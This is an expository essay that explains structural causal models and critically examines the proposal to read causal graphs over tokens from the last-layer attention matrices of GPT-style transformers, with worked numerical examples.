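# Reading causal graphs over output tokens from the last-layer attention of GPT-style transformers

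## Attention in the last layer and structural causal models

GPT-style language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Attention carries information from one token to another, using a table of weights that the model computes anew for each text. Researchers at Intel Labs have proposed reading the last layer's table as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from tokens to the later tokens they helped produce. The proposal is hard to judge without knowing the basics of both transformers and causal modelling.

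### One attention head

A language model gets the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on what came before. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as

P(t1, ..., tn) = P(t1) × P(t2 | t1) × ... × P(tn | t1, ..., tn-1).

GPT-style models compute those factors with a transformer, a neural-network design introduced in 2017. The model turns each token into a vector of d numbers, called its embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. Y denotes the table of vectors that enters a given layer, with one row per position in the text.

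Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head multiplies every row of Y by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which gives each position a query, a key and a value vector. The inner product of the query at position i with the key at position j is a score, which Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, interpret as how much token j matters for the current prediction. The head divides each score by the square root of d_K, the number of entries in a key vector. Queries and keys enter only through these products, so one can merge their matrices into a single W_QK = W_Q W_K^T / sqrt(d_K). The full matrix of scaled scores is then Y W_QK Y^T.

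Two operations turn scores into weights. The causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever j comes later in the text than i. Softmax then takes the exponential of every score and divides it by the total for its row. The result is the attention matrix,

A = softmax(Y W_QK Y^T),

whose entry (i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j. (The word "causal" in "causal mask" refers only to order in time. A mask of this kind is standard in GPT-style models and implies nothing about cause and effect among the words.)

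Take a text of three tokens, and suppose that the scores in the second row are 1 and 1 and those in the third row 0, 1 and 2. The attention matrix is then:

| | position 1 | position 2 | position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **position 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **position 2** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **position 3** | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The entries of A above the diagonal are zero because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so A is lower triangular. Each row sums to 1 because softmax divides by the row total. The first position can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1. Every entry on or below the diagonal is positive, though it may be tiny, because the exponential of a finite number is positive.

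The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors, which are the rows of V = Y W_V. The output embeddings are the rows of Z = AV. In the example, the third row of Z is 0.09 times the first value vector plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.67 times the third.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices and therefore its own A, and adds their combined output to the vector already present at each position. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, another matrix and softmax turn the vector at position i into a probability distribution over the vocabulary for token i+1. This is a prediction because the mask restricts the vector at position i to information from tokens up to i. A model that reads tokens t0 to t(n-1) thus predicts t1 to tn.

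*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) points out that one token's vector can influence another's only through multiplication by the attention matrix A. Tokens therefore interact for the last time in the last layer. The paper takes its causal graph from that layer and treats all the earlier layers as preparing context. The learned matrices stay fixed after training, but A changes with every text, so a graph derived from A applies only to one text and, if there are several heads, to one head.

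### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives its variable as a function of that variable's direct causes, or parents, and of a noise term U, which stands for whatever the model leaves out:

X_i = f_i(parents of X_i, U_i).

A full specification also includes a probability distribution over the noise terms. The equality sign works in one direction only. *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2017) describes the equation as a natural process that uses the values on the right to assign a value to the left. The graph has an arrow from every parent to its child. If no variable can be reached from itself by following the arrows, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

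A garden with a sprinkler makes a convenient example. Let rain be in millimetres, the sprinkler's running time in minutes, and the wetness of the ground in points on a moisture gauge. A controller shortens the running time by two minutes for each millimetre of rain:

rain = U1

sprinkler = -2 × rain + U2

wetness = 0.8 × rain + 0.25 × sprinkler + U3

The noise terms may have nonzero means, so U2 includes the sprinkler's normal running time. The graph has arrows from rain to sprinkler, from rain to wetness, and from sprinkler to wetness.

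The direct effect of one variable on another is the change in the second when someone raises the first by one unit and holds everything else fixed. For rain on wetness, it is 0.8. When the sprinkler isn't held fixed, an extra millimetre of rain also takes two minutes off its running time, which lowers wetness by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 points. The total effect is therefore 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3. The general rule in a linear model is to multiply the direct effects along each directed path and add up the products. Pearl traces this rule back to the early days of path analysis.

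Matrices do this bookkeeping for all pairs at once. Let G be the direct-effect matrix, in which G(i, j) is the direct effect of variable j on variable i. The whole model is then X = GX + U. Moving GX to the left gives (I - G)X = U, where I is the identity matrix, and so

X = (I - G)^-1 U, with (I - G)^-1 = I + G + G^2 + ... + G^(n-1).

The power G^k collects the paths that consist of k arrows, and the series stops because no directed path through n variables of a DAG can have more than n-1 of them. For the garden, (I - G)^-1 comes out as:

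| | rain | sprinkler | wetness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rain** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **sprinkler** | -2 | 1 | 0 |
| **wetness** | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 |

The table's rows are effects and its columns are causes. When the variables are ordered so that causes come before effects, the table is lower triangular, like a masked attention matrix. Its diagonal is all ones because each noise term enters its own variable with a coefficient of one.

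### What a graph implies about independence

Investigators usually don't know the equations, so they have to infer the graph from data. Most methods use conditional independence as evidence. Two variables A and B are independent given C if, once C is known, learning A doesn't change the probabilities for B. In symbols, P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

Pearl's d-separation criterion lets one read such independencies off the arrows. A path here is any trail of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Fixing the middle variable blocks a path that runs through a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). A collider (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless B or something downstream of B is fixed. If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set.

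The garden example also helps explain colliders, which people find odd. If the sprinkler runs on a fixed timer, rain no longer affects it, and the two are independent because the only path between them has a collider at wetness. But if the ground is wet, learning that the night was dry makes it much more likely that the sprinkler ran, so rain and sprinkler are dependent given wetness. Adding a fourth variable, the slipperiness of the paving, which depends only on how wet the ground is, creates a chain from rain through wetness to slipperiness. Rain predicts slipperiness, but it adds no information once the wetness is known.

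Moving from graphs to data and back requires two assumptions. The first, the causal Markov property, is that each variable is independent of everything except its own effects, given its direct causes. This holds in any acyclic SCM with independent noise terms. It can fail when there is a hidden common cause, an unobserved variable that influences two or more observed ones.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data follows from the graph and none is a numerical accident. If each minute of sprinkling added 0.4 points of wetness instead of 0.25, for example, the total effect of rain would be 0.8 - 2 × 0.4 = 0. Rain and wetness would be independent despite the arrow between them, and a method that assumes faithfulness would delete that arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) cites a proof that in linear models such exact cancellations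 form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random would almost never produce one. This is less reassuring when something has tuned the parameters, as with a garden controller designed to keep the ground equally wet in all weather.

Even under both assumptions, independence tests often cannot determine which way the arrows point. For example, A → B → C, the reversed chain, and the fork A ← B → C all imply only that A and C are independent given B. Knowing the time order helps a great deal. According to the encyclopedia, a theorem by Pearl shows that the probabilities determine the graph uniquely if only earlier variables can cause later ones, there are no hidden common causes, and the Markov property and two milder conditions hold. When hidden common causes are possible, the usual output is a partial ancestral graph, which marks the arrow ends that the tests could not settle.

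### Three rungs

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

Association concerns what an observer can infer about one variable from another. In the original garden, suppose that the rain and the sprinkler's noise term each have a variance of 1. If someone records wetness and running time over many days and fits a line, each extra minute of sprinkling goes with 0.07 points *less* wetness. This is because the sprinkler runs longest on dry days, when the lack of rain reduces wetness more than the sprinkler increases it.

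Intervening on the running time means setting it by hand. This removes the sprinkler's equation, and with it the arrow from rain, but leaves the other equations unchanged. An extra minute then adds 0.25 points to the wetness. This effect differs even in sign from the slope observed without intervention, and more data on wetness and running time alone would not reconcile the two. An observer who knows the graph and has also recorded the rain can recover the effect by comparing days with equal rainfall, where the fitted slope is 0.25. The observer uses the graph to decide which variables to hold fixed, so a wrong graph can lead to a wrong estimate.

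A counterfactual question is about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that interventional questions are typically about the future, whereas counterfactual ones are about events that have already happened. Suppose that on one day 5 mm of rain fell, the sprinkler ran for 12 minutes and the gauge stood at 9. The equations then give U2 = 22 and U3 = 2 for that day. If no rain had fallen and those values had stayed the same, the sprinkler would have run for 22 minutes and the gauge would have stood at 7.5. Answering such a question requires the equations and the noise terms as well as the arrows.

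### From recommender systems to GPT

The idea of taking causal graphs from attention began outside language modelling. In *CLEAR* (2022), Nisimov, Rohekar and colleagues at Intel Labs studied BERT4Rec, a transformer that recommends items, in this case films, based on a user's earlier choices. They multiplied its last-layer attention matrix by its own transpose to get a covariance matrix, then ran a causal-discovery algorithm on the resulting correlations to produce one graph per user session. They used each graph to find a small set of past choices whose removal changed the recommendation. This set was smaller than the one found by a search guided by raw attention weights in about half of the sessions, and larger in only 8%. They did not claim that such recommenders learn causal graphs, and regarded each graph as "a projection of the model".

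By October 2023, Rohekar and colleagues had extended the method to BERT, a language model without a causal mask, in a NeurIPS 2023 paper. They also argued for a broader claim, that self-attention estimates the equations of a linear SCM for each input. The core calculation was still the attention matrix times its transpose. They added a theoretical argument for trusting the result, which assumes that an SCM generated every sequence in the training data. It is far from obvious that ordinary text meets this condition.

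Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) presented the version for GPT-style models in *Causal World Representation in the GPT Model*, a December 2024 paper for a NeurIPS workshop on causality and large models. They used the triangular shape that the mask gives to A, and tested the idea on a model trained on games of Othello. They acknowledge that attention by itself supports only inference on the first rung, and that inferring causal relations requires further assumptions. The full paper, *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Yehezkel Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025), appeared at ICML in July 2025 and added experiments on chess. (Rohekar and Yehezkel Rohekar are the same person.) The claim in its abstract is also slightly bolder, covering causal graphs for "input sequences" without the workshop abstract's restriction to sequences that resemble the training data.

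The GPT version of the claim is that dividing each row of a last-layer head's attention matrix by that row's diagonal entry gives the matrix of total effects in a linear SCM whose variables are the output tokens of a single sequence. Conditional independence tests on the correlations this matrix implies should then recover the causal graph behind the sequence, as far as such tests can determine it.

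## What the nodes and edges of the graph stand for

The graph has one node for each output token, so a word that occurs twice gets two nodes. An arrow from node j to node i means that token j has a nonzero direct effect, G(i, j), on token i. The causal mask leaves no weights from later tokens to earlier ones, so arrows can only run forward in the text. The nodes get their values from the output embeddings Z, a matrix with a row for each position and a column for each direction in which the head projects its input. Rohekar and colleagues treat each column as one set of values for all the nodes.

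Rohekar and colleagues illustrate the idea in their ICML paper with Othello, a board game in which each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's. They take four moves, numbered 0 to 3, and draw arrows from 0 to 2, from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 3. G then has only three nonzero entries: G(2, 0), G(3, 0) and G(3, 1). No directed path has more than one arrow, so every total effect is also a direct effect. The graph also implies that moves 0 and 1 are independent, because the only path between them has a collider at move 3. Moves 2 and 3 are dependent because move 0 is a cause of both, but they are independent given move 0.

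Each head has its own graph, so for a model with k heads in its last layer, the authors assume that an ensemble of k SCMs generated each sequence. The Othello model has eight heads in its last layer, so their 1,000 test games yield 8,000 graphs. It's hard to say what it means for one game to come from eight causal models at once. In 2023 Rohekar and colleagues pointed out that the layer combines the heads' outputs linearly, and suggested viewing this as a mixture model. But in a statistical mixture each sample comes from one component, picked at random, whereas a transformer layer adds up the contributions of all its heads for every token. If one head's graph has an arrow from move 0 to move 3 and another's doesn't, the theory gives no way to decide which is right.

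The graph comes from the last layer, where tokens interact for the last time. Context from earlier layers enters through the value vectors, which serve as the noise terms in the SCM. The arrows can therefore miss dependencies that arose in earlier layers. If an earlier layer has already copied the relevant information from token j to position i, the last layer does not have to copy it again, so the weight A(i, j) may be tiny even though the prediction depends heavily on token j.

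### From embeddings to tokens

Attention operates on vectors, but the proposed graph has tokens as its nodes. For models like BERT, Rohekar and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. They call a probability space "SCM-consistent" if every sequence in it was generated by a structural causal model (SCM), possibly a different one for each sequence. G_s denotes the causal graph of the SCM that generated sequence s. Their Assumption 1 is that the model learned from sequences from such a space, and that each output embedding uniquely represents the token at its position.

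Theorem 1 concerns constraint-based algorithms, which infer graphs from conditional independence tests. Suppose such an algorithm is sound, meaning that correct test results never lead it to a false conclusion. If it tests for independence using the covariance matrix AA^T, where A comes from the deepest layer, then the set of graphs it cannot rule out will include G_s. The proof goes as follows:

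1. Training makes each output embedding predict its own token, so different tokens have different embeddings.
2. Causal relations among the tokens therefore carry over to the embeddings, and the two have the same graph.
3. The attention layer acts as an SCM over the output embeddings, with covariance matrix AA^T.
4. Tests based on AA^T recover the graph over the embeddings, up to the usual ambiguities, and hence the graph over the tokens.

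I-to-one correspondence is doing a lot of work in step 2.

Attention adds information from other tokens to each embedding, so independent tokens can have dependent embeddings. Suppose that two tokens record independent coin tosses, and that the second token's embedding contains both results. The second toss can be read off that embedding without error, so the embedding uniquely represents its token, but it also depends on the first token's embedding. If each embedding depended only on its own token, it would just be a new label for that token, and every independence between tokens would carry over to the embeddings. Assumption 1 could be read more strictly as requiring this, which would make step 2 valid, but Z = AV would then violate the assumption whenever a token attends to any other.

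The paper acknowledges a different limitation, which is that no model predicts perfectly outside trivial cases, and prediction errors can distort the attention matrix and therefore the tests and the graph. It also adds a corollary for sequences whose graph has no causal meaning. The corollary states that the graph over the embeddings and the graph over the tokens have the same d-separations, so one can still use the embedding graph to reason about independence among tokens. But the corollary depends on the theorem, so the coin example counts against it too.

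GPT-style models fit Assumption 1 much less well than BERT does. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, and it uses the output embedding at a position to predict the word at that position. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that a GPT-style model uses the output embedding to score every possible next token. The embedding encodes a distribution, and if several tokens could come next, it cannot identify the one that does. In the Othello test games, a program picked each move uniformly at random from the legal ones, so even a perfect model would have the same output embedding whichever legal move came next. Assumption 1 therefore fails for output tokens wherever the next token is uncertain, which is most of the time in ordinary text.

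Rohekar and colleagues argue that GPT's last attention layer captures the causal structure underlying the output tokens, because GPT is trained to predict the next token and tokens interact only through attention. I think those premises imply at most that the last layer supplies whatever information from other positions the predictions still need at that stage.

 That information need not take the form of a causal graph over tokens.

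### The one-step shift

Each position in a GPT-style model involves two tokens, the one it reads and the one it predicts:

| position | token read | token predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | t0 | t1 |
| 1 | t1 | t2 |
| 2 | t2 | t3 |
| 3 | t3 | t4 |

Rohekar and colleagues do not make clear which token a node stands for. They refer to output tokens when they derive the graph and to input tokens when they explain how to learn it, and their Othello example labels the nodes with the moves played.

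If node j stands for the output token t(j+1), the weight A(i, j) should reflect the influence of t(j+1) on t(i+1), but the model computes the value vector at position j before t(j+1) appears. If ten moves are legal, that vector is the same whichever one the player picks. It can contain a prediction of the move, which may be a good substitute when the next token is nearly certain, but the actual move first enters the model at position j+1.

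If node j instead stands for the input token, t(j), the value vector does contain the right token, but the arrow ends at the wrong token. Row i of the matrix feeds into the prediction of t(i+1), so A(i, j) concerns the influence of t(j) on t(i+1), not on t(i).

A simple example is a text of Hs and Ts that starts at random, in which each letter repeats the one before it with 90% probability, whatever came earlier. The true graph is a chain, t0 → t1 → t2 and so on, and neighbouring letters have a correlation of 0.8. The best prediction of t(i+1) requires only t(i), which is already at position i, so a head can put all its weight on its own position without making the prediction worse. In the limit A is the identity matrix, and dividing each row by its diagonal entry leaves it unchanged. Setting (I - G)^-1 = I then gives G = 0, a graph with no arrows, which wrongly implies that all the letters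 are independent.

More training wouldn't help, since the predictions are already as good as they can be. The task doesn't force the head to behave this way either. The layer adds the head's output to the vector already at each position, and that vector contains t(i). If the value vectors were all zero, the head could distribute its attention weights in any way without changing the predictions. So models with identical predictions can have different graphs.

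The Othello example may have the same problem. Its graph has no arrow from move 0 to move 1, but if these are the first two moves of a game, the rules make move 1 depend on move 0. Black's first move flips one of White's two discs, and White's reply must use the other. Two of Black's four possible openings allow one set of three replies, and the other two allow a completely different set. The model predicts move 1 at position 0, which can attend only to itself, so the attention weight is 1 however strongly move 0 influences move 1.

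One could fix the example of the Hs and Ts by relabelling the edges so that A(i, j) describes the influence of t(j) on t(i+1). The identity matrix would then give the right chain. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) defines edges this way for transformers trained on time series, with arrows from past inputs to the value that the model predicts next. However, it derives the graph from the sensitivity of each prediction to each input, rather than from attention.

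Relabelling would undermine the total-effect reading. A(i, i) would become the influence of t(i) on t(i+1), which is the strongest influence in many texts. The total-effect reading treats the diagonal as the effect of each variable's own noise term and rescales it to 1 in every row, so it would erase the differences between these influences.

### Adding a token to the text

Rohekar and colleagues allow an appended token to add arrows into its own node, but they require the relations among the earlier nodes to stay the same. This is sensible for a causal graph because later events can't change what caused earlier ones.

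For the attention matrix, the causal mask guarantees it. A new token has no effect on the vectors at earlier positions, so the old scores stay the same. The old rows gain only a masked entry, which is zero. In the three-token table from the previous section, for example, a fourth token would add a row and a column but leave the existing nine numbers alone. Let L be the rescaled attention matrix before the addition, and r the new row without its diagonal entry. With a semicolon separating the rows of blocks, the new matrix and its inverse are

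L' = [L, 0; r, 1] and L'^-1 = [L^-1, 0; -rL^-1, 1].

Under the total-effect reading, G = I - L^-1. The new direct-effect matrix is therefore

G' = I - L'^-1 = [G, 0; rL^-1, 0].

The direct effects among the old tokens stay the same, and those on the new token are rL^-1. The covariances among the old tokens also stay the same, because the top left block of L'L'^T is LL^T.

This derivation uses only the causal mask. It would also work for a model with random weights reading random text, so persistence is no evidence that the graph is causal. BERT has no causal mask, so an extra word can change every entry of A.

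Persistence also means that later text cannot change the weights among earlier tokens. The last chapter of a detective novel may reveal that one person was behind two events in the first chapter, but the weights among the first chapter's tokens stay the same.

### The source of the text and the model's computation

The graph could describe either the process that produced the sequence or the model's own computation, and the two can differ. For example, a chess player may move a bishop because the opponent has just attacked it, while a model may predict the same move because bishops often move at that stage of the game. The player's choice and the model's prediction then depend on different earlier moves.

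Rohekar and colleagues make claims about both the source of the sequences and the model. They assume that SCMs generated each sequence, and they suggest that GPT may use a causal world model to generate the next token. The same graph would describe the source and the model if the model had learned the source process and reproduced it in its last layer. But a model can predict well without doing this, as the example of the Hs and Ts shows.

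When a model writes the text, the source process is the model's computation plus the random draw that selects each token. But the test games came from a program that chose among legal moves at random, whereas the models had learned from games that people were trying to win. Since the test games have no strategy behind them, any arrow that reflects strategy must describe the model.

In *SEQ2CAUSE*, Hugo Math (2026) defines a source graph for a single sequence. Its nodes are time steps, and an arrow connects one step to a later one if and only if the event at the first directly caused the event at the second. Such a graph can show that this fire caused this smoke, but the general claim that fire causes smoke is about a population and belongs in a graph whose nodes are types of event.

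Math finds the graph for a single sequence from the model's predictions, not its attention weights. Because one sequence lacks the necessary variation, the method samples alternative histories from the model and measures how much an earlier event changes the predicted probability of a later one. Its guarantees require predictions close to the true probabilities at every step and no hidden common causes. These conditions are strong, but they connect the graph to the process that generated the sequence. Models with the same predictions get the same graph, whereas graphs based on attention can differ between such models.

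A model can also represent a causal graph outside its attention weights. In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) trained a GPT-style transformer on data from linear Gaussian SCMs, and it learned to answer counterfactual questions about SCMs for which it had seen interventional data but no counterfactual examples. They decoded the SCM from the vectors that pass between the layers, and manipulating this representation changed the model's output in predictable ways. The variables of that SCM are the things the text describes, not the text's tokens.

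Whichever process the attention graph describes, its arrows are inferred from associations, not interventions. Attention by itself supports only rung-1 (associational) inference, so Rohekar and colleagues assume the causal Markov property and faithfulness to infer the arrows. An arrow from move 0 to move 3 is therefore a hypothesis about what would happen if someone changed move 0, and only experiments on the game or the model could test it.

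### Attention maps and attribution graphs

A simpler way to get a graph from attention is to draw an arrow wherever a weight exceeds some threshold. Rohekar and colleagues mention earlier causal-discovery methods that do this. The result can differ a lot from their own graph, because on the total-effect reading the weights include indirect effects. Take a chain of three tokens in which the first has a direct effect of 1.5 on the second, and the second has a direct effect of 1 on the third. The first token then has a total effect of 1.5 on the third, with no arrow between them. An attention matrix with these total effects is:

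| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **token 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **token 2** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **token 3** | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Token 3 gives more weight to token 1 than to token 2, its only direct cause, so any threshold low enough to keep the true arrow from 2 to 3 also keeps a false one from 1 to 3. An independence test that controls for token 2 can remove the false arrow. With noise terms of variance 1, the covariance of tokens 1 and 3 is 1.5, and token 2 accounts for 1.5 × 3.25 / 3.25 = 1.5, which leaves a covariance of zero.

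Attribution graphs represent the model's computation. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses them to study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model is given retrieved documents to answer from. In its graphs, each node is one token position at one layer, and an arrow means that the vector at one node contributes to the vector at another. For a text of 100 tokens and a model with 12 layers, the graph would have 1,200 nodes, compared with 100 in the attention graph of a single head. The nodes of a circuit are instead parts of the model, such as heads and neurons, that together perform some task, and the same circuit can operate on many texts.

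An attribution graph has nodes for every layer, so it can show information moving from token 1 to token 2 in one layer and on to token 3 in the next. The attention graph cannot show the first step. Whatever token 1 contributed to token 2's vector before the last layer is already part of token 2's value vector, and the SCM treats it as noise.

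## The total-effect reading of attention weights

The total-effect reading equates the rescaled attention matrix, L, with the matrix of total effects, (I - G)^-1. The argument that Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues give for the equation comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. The equations are linear. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a noise term, so X = GX + U.
2. There are no cycles, and token order is a causal order. G(i, j) can differ from zero only if token j comes before token i.
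3. The noise terms are independent of one another and have equal variance.
4. The value vectors are the noise. Each column of V is one draw of U, with one number per position.
5. The output embeddings are the variables. Each column of Z, up to a change of scale in each row, is the draw of X that results.
6. Therefore L = (I - G)^-1.

Independence is doubtful, because earlier layers have already mixed information between positions, but the algebra takes it for granted.

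### From the premises to the equation

Replacing the X on the right of X = GX + U with GX + U, and repeating the step, gives X = U + GU + G^2 U and so on. No directed path through n tokens has more than n-1 arrows, so the series stops there:

X = (I + G + G^2 + ... + G^(n-1)) U = (I - G)^-1 U.

As in the garden example, each power of G sums the effects along all paths of one length. Entry (i, j) of G^2 adds up G(i, k) × G(k, j) over every token k between j and i, which gives the effect through one intermediate token. The number of paths doubles with each extra token in between, so token 1 can affect token 20 along 262,144 paths.

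*Identifying Causal Effects with Computer Algebra* (2010) calls each entry of this inverse a "total effect". Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2019), in *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment*, define the term more generally as the rate at which the expected value of one variable changes as an intervention changes another. That rate usually depends on the value the intervention sets, but in a linear model it is constant.

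An attention head computes Z = AV, which has the same form: a lower triangular matrix times a table with one row per position. Writing M for (I - G)^-1, the third row of each equation is:

Z_3 = A(3, 1) V_1 + A(3, 2) V_2 + A(3, 3) V_3

X_3 = M(3, 1) U_1 + M(3, 2) U_2 + U_3

The only difference in form is the last coefficient. A variable's own noise term enters with a coefficient of 1, whereas a position's own value vector enters with weight A(3, 3). Dividing the row by A(3, 3) removes the difference. With D for the diagonal of A, the same step for all rows is

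D^-1 Z = D^-1 A V = LV.

If V is the noise and D^-1 Z is the variables, then L takes the place of (I - G)^-1.

Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues also argue from covariances. If the noise terms are independent with variance 1, the SCM gives its variables the covariance matrix MM^T, and the attention head gives LL^T. The paper sets the two equal and then treats L and M as having the same meaning, entry by entry. This step depends on the premise about order, because equal products don't generally imply equal factors. For any rotation Q, LQ gives the same product as L. Under that premise, L and M are both lower triangular. If LL^T = MM^T, then M^-1 L = M^T (L^T)^-1. The left side is lower triangular and the right side is upper triangular, so both are diagonal. Since L and M have ones on their diagonals, both sides are the identity, and L = M.

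This construction works for every head. The diagonal weights of a masked attention matrix are always positive, so L exists and has an inverse of the same triangular shape, and I - L^-1 is always the direct-effect matrix of some acyclic linear SCM. Because this is true even of a head with random weights, a matching SCM is no evidence for the total-effect reading, which depends on whether its premises hold.

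### What the division does

Dividing by the diagonal entry cancels the row total in the softmax. With s(i, j) for the score that position i gives to position j, this leaves

L(i, j) = A(i, j) / A(i, i) = exp(s(i, j) - s(i, i)).

On this reading, the total effect of token j on token i depends only on the difference between position i's attention scores for j and for itself. The effect exceeds 1 when the score for j is higher. The total effects of the earlier tokens on token i add up to 1/A(i, i) - 1, which equals 1 when position i's attention weight on itself is one half.

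Since exponentials are positive, no total effect can be zero or negative under this reading. The garden controller shortens the sprinkler's running time by two minutes per millimetre of rain, so rain has a total effect of -2 on running time, which no attention matrix can express. Recording the sprinkler's idle time instead would make that entry positive but make the sprinkler's effect on wetness negative. For this reason, attention matrices cannot represent many ordinary causal systems.

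The 2023 version of the argument handles scale differently. Rohekar and colleagues match A itself to (I - G)^-1 Λ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix that gives the scale of each noise term. They were working with BERT, whose attention matrix isn't triangular, and they call the match an analogy. For a masked matrix it would be exact. The diagonal of (I - G)^-1 is all ones, so Λ must equal D, and

(I - G)^-1 = A D^-1.

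This divides each column of A by its diagonal entry, instead of each row as in the 2025 version. The total effect of j on i becomes A(i, j) / A(j, j) rather than A(i, j) / A(i, i).

The two versions describe the same SCM in different units. Going from rows to columns multiplies each direct effect G(i, j) by A(i, i) / A(j, j), which is positive, so every arrow remains and keeps its sign. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, discuss the same change of units, which turns any linear SCM with unequal noise into one with equal noise by dividing each variable by the standard deviation of its noise term. They call this rescaling "fine-tuned", because a researcher with ordinary data doesn't know those standard deviations. In an attention head, they can be read from the diagonal of A, provided the value vectors have equal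 variance.

The division also doesn't affect which arrows the independence tests find. Since AA^T = D(LL^T)D, the two covariance matrices differ only in the units of each variable, and correlations don't depend on units. Yehezkel Rohekar and colleagues say that the triangular form with ones on its diagonal lets them treat different attention matrices alike, but their tests use correlations, so the division matters only for the sizes of the effects.

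### Getting back to direct effects

Solving L = (I - G)^-1 for the direct effects gives

G = I - L^-1.

The matrix inverse hides what is going on, so it helps to write out a single entry. Multiplying both sides of L = (I - G)^-1 by I - G gives L = I + GL, and hence, for j before i,

G(i, j) = L(i, j) - the sum of G(i, k) × L(k, j) over all tokens k between j and i.

Each term in the sum is the part of token j's effect that reaches token i by a final arrow from k. Subtracting all of these terms leaves the part that reaches i by an arrow from j itself. This rearranges the usual definition of an indirect effect, which *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (2011) gives as the total effect minus the direct effect.

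Take a text of three tokens with L(2, 1) = 0.5 and L(3, 2) = 0.6. Nothing lies between neighbours, so these are also direct effects. Token 1 can affect token 3 directly or through token 2, and the route through token 2 contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The direct effect is therefore

G(3, 1) = L(3, 1) - 0.3.

Three attention rows that differ only modestly put the direct effect on either side of zero:

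| L(3, 1) | weights of token 3 on tokens 1, 2 and 3 | direct effect of token 1 on token 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.158, 0.316, 0.526 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.111, 0.333, 0.556 | -0.1 |

With L(3, 1) = 0.3, almost a sixth of token 3's attention goes to token 1, which has no direct effect on it. Token 2 mediates all of the influence. With L(3, 1) = 0.4, only a quarter of the total effect is direct. A picture of the raw weights would look much the same in both cases.

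The direct effect can also be negative when the weight is positive, as it is when L(3, 1) = 0.2. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) recounts an example from Hesslow about the contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of thrombosis directly but lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. Token 1 can stand for stopping the pill, token 2 for pregnancy and token 3 for thrombosis. Stopping the pill lowers the risk directly, by 0.1 say, and raises it by 0.3 through pregnancy, so the total effect is 0.2 even though the direct effect is -0.1.

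A direct effect of exactly zero requires L(3, 1) = L(3, 2) × L(2, 1). In terms of the scores, the condition is

s(3, 1) - s(3, 2) = s(2, 1) - s(2, 2),

so positions 2 and 3 must prefer token 1 to token 2 by precisely the same margin. Scores drawn at random would practically never do so, because, as *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) notes, the solutions of a non-trivial polynomial equation have measure zero. Near misses are another matter. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, show for linear models that parameters can easily land close to such a surface even though they almost never land on it.

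If the source lacks an arrow, someone writing an SCM can set that direct effect to zero, as in G(3, 1) = 0. But a head learns scores, not direct effects, so training would have to bring about the equality above separately for each missing arrow.

Arrows between neighbours can never be missing, because G(i, i-1) equals L(i, i-1), which is positive. Yet the three arrows missing from the four-move Othello example are 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, all of which are between neighbours. The published graph must therefore be an approximation, in which a statistical test has treated small effects as zero.

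If all positions have the same query vector, the score margins are equal everywhere, and every direct effect except those between neighbours is exactly zero. The simplest case is a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. Each entry of L on or below the diagonal is then 1, and G has ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The resulting graph is a clean chain from each token to the next, even though the attention weights don't depend on what the tokens are.

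A total effect cannot cancel to zero in an attention head, because the weights are positive. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) lists such cancellations among the ways faithfulness fails. This kind of failure is therefore less of a concern here, at least for tests that hold nothing else fixed.

### Total effects or direct effects?

The algebra would also work if attention weights were direct effects. One could set the entries below the diagonal of L equal to G and compute the total effects from that. In the last row of the table, this would change token 1's direct effect on token 3 from -0.1 to 0.2.

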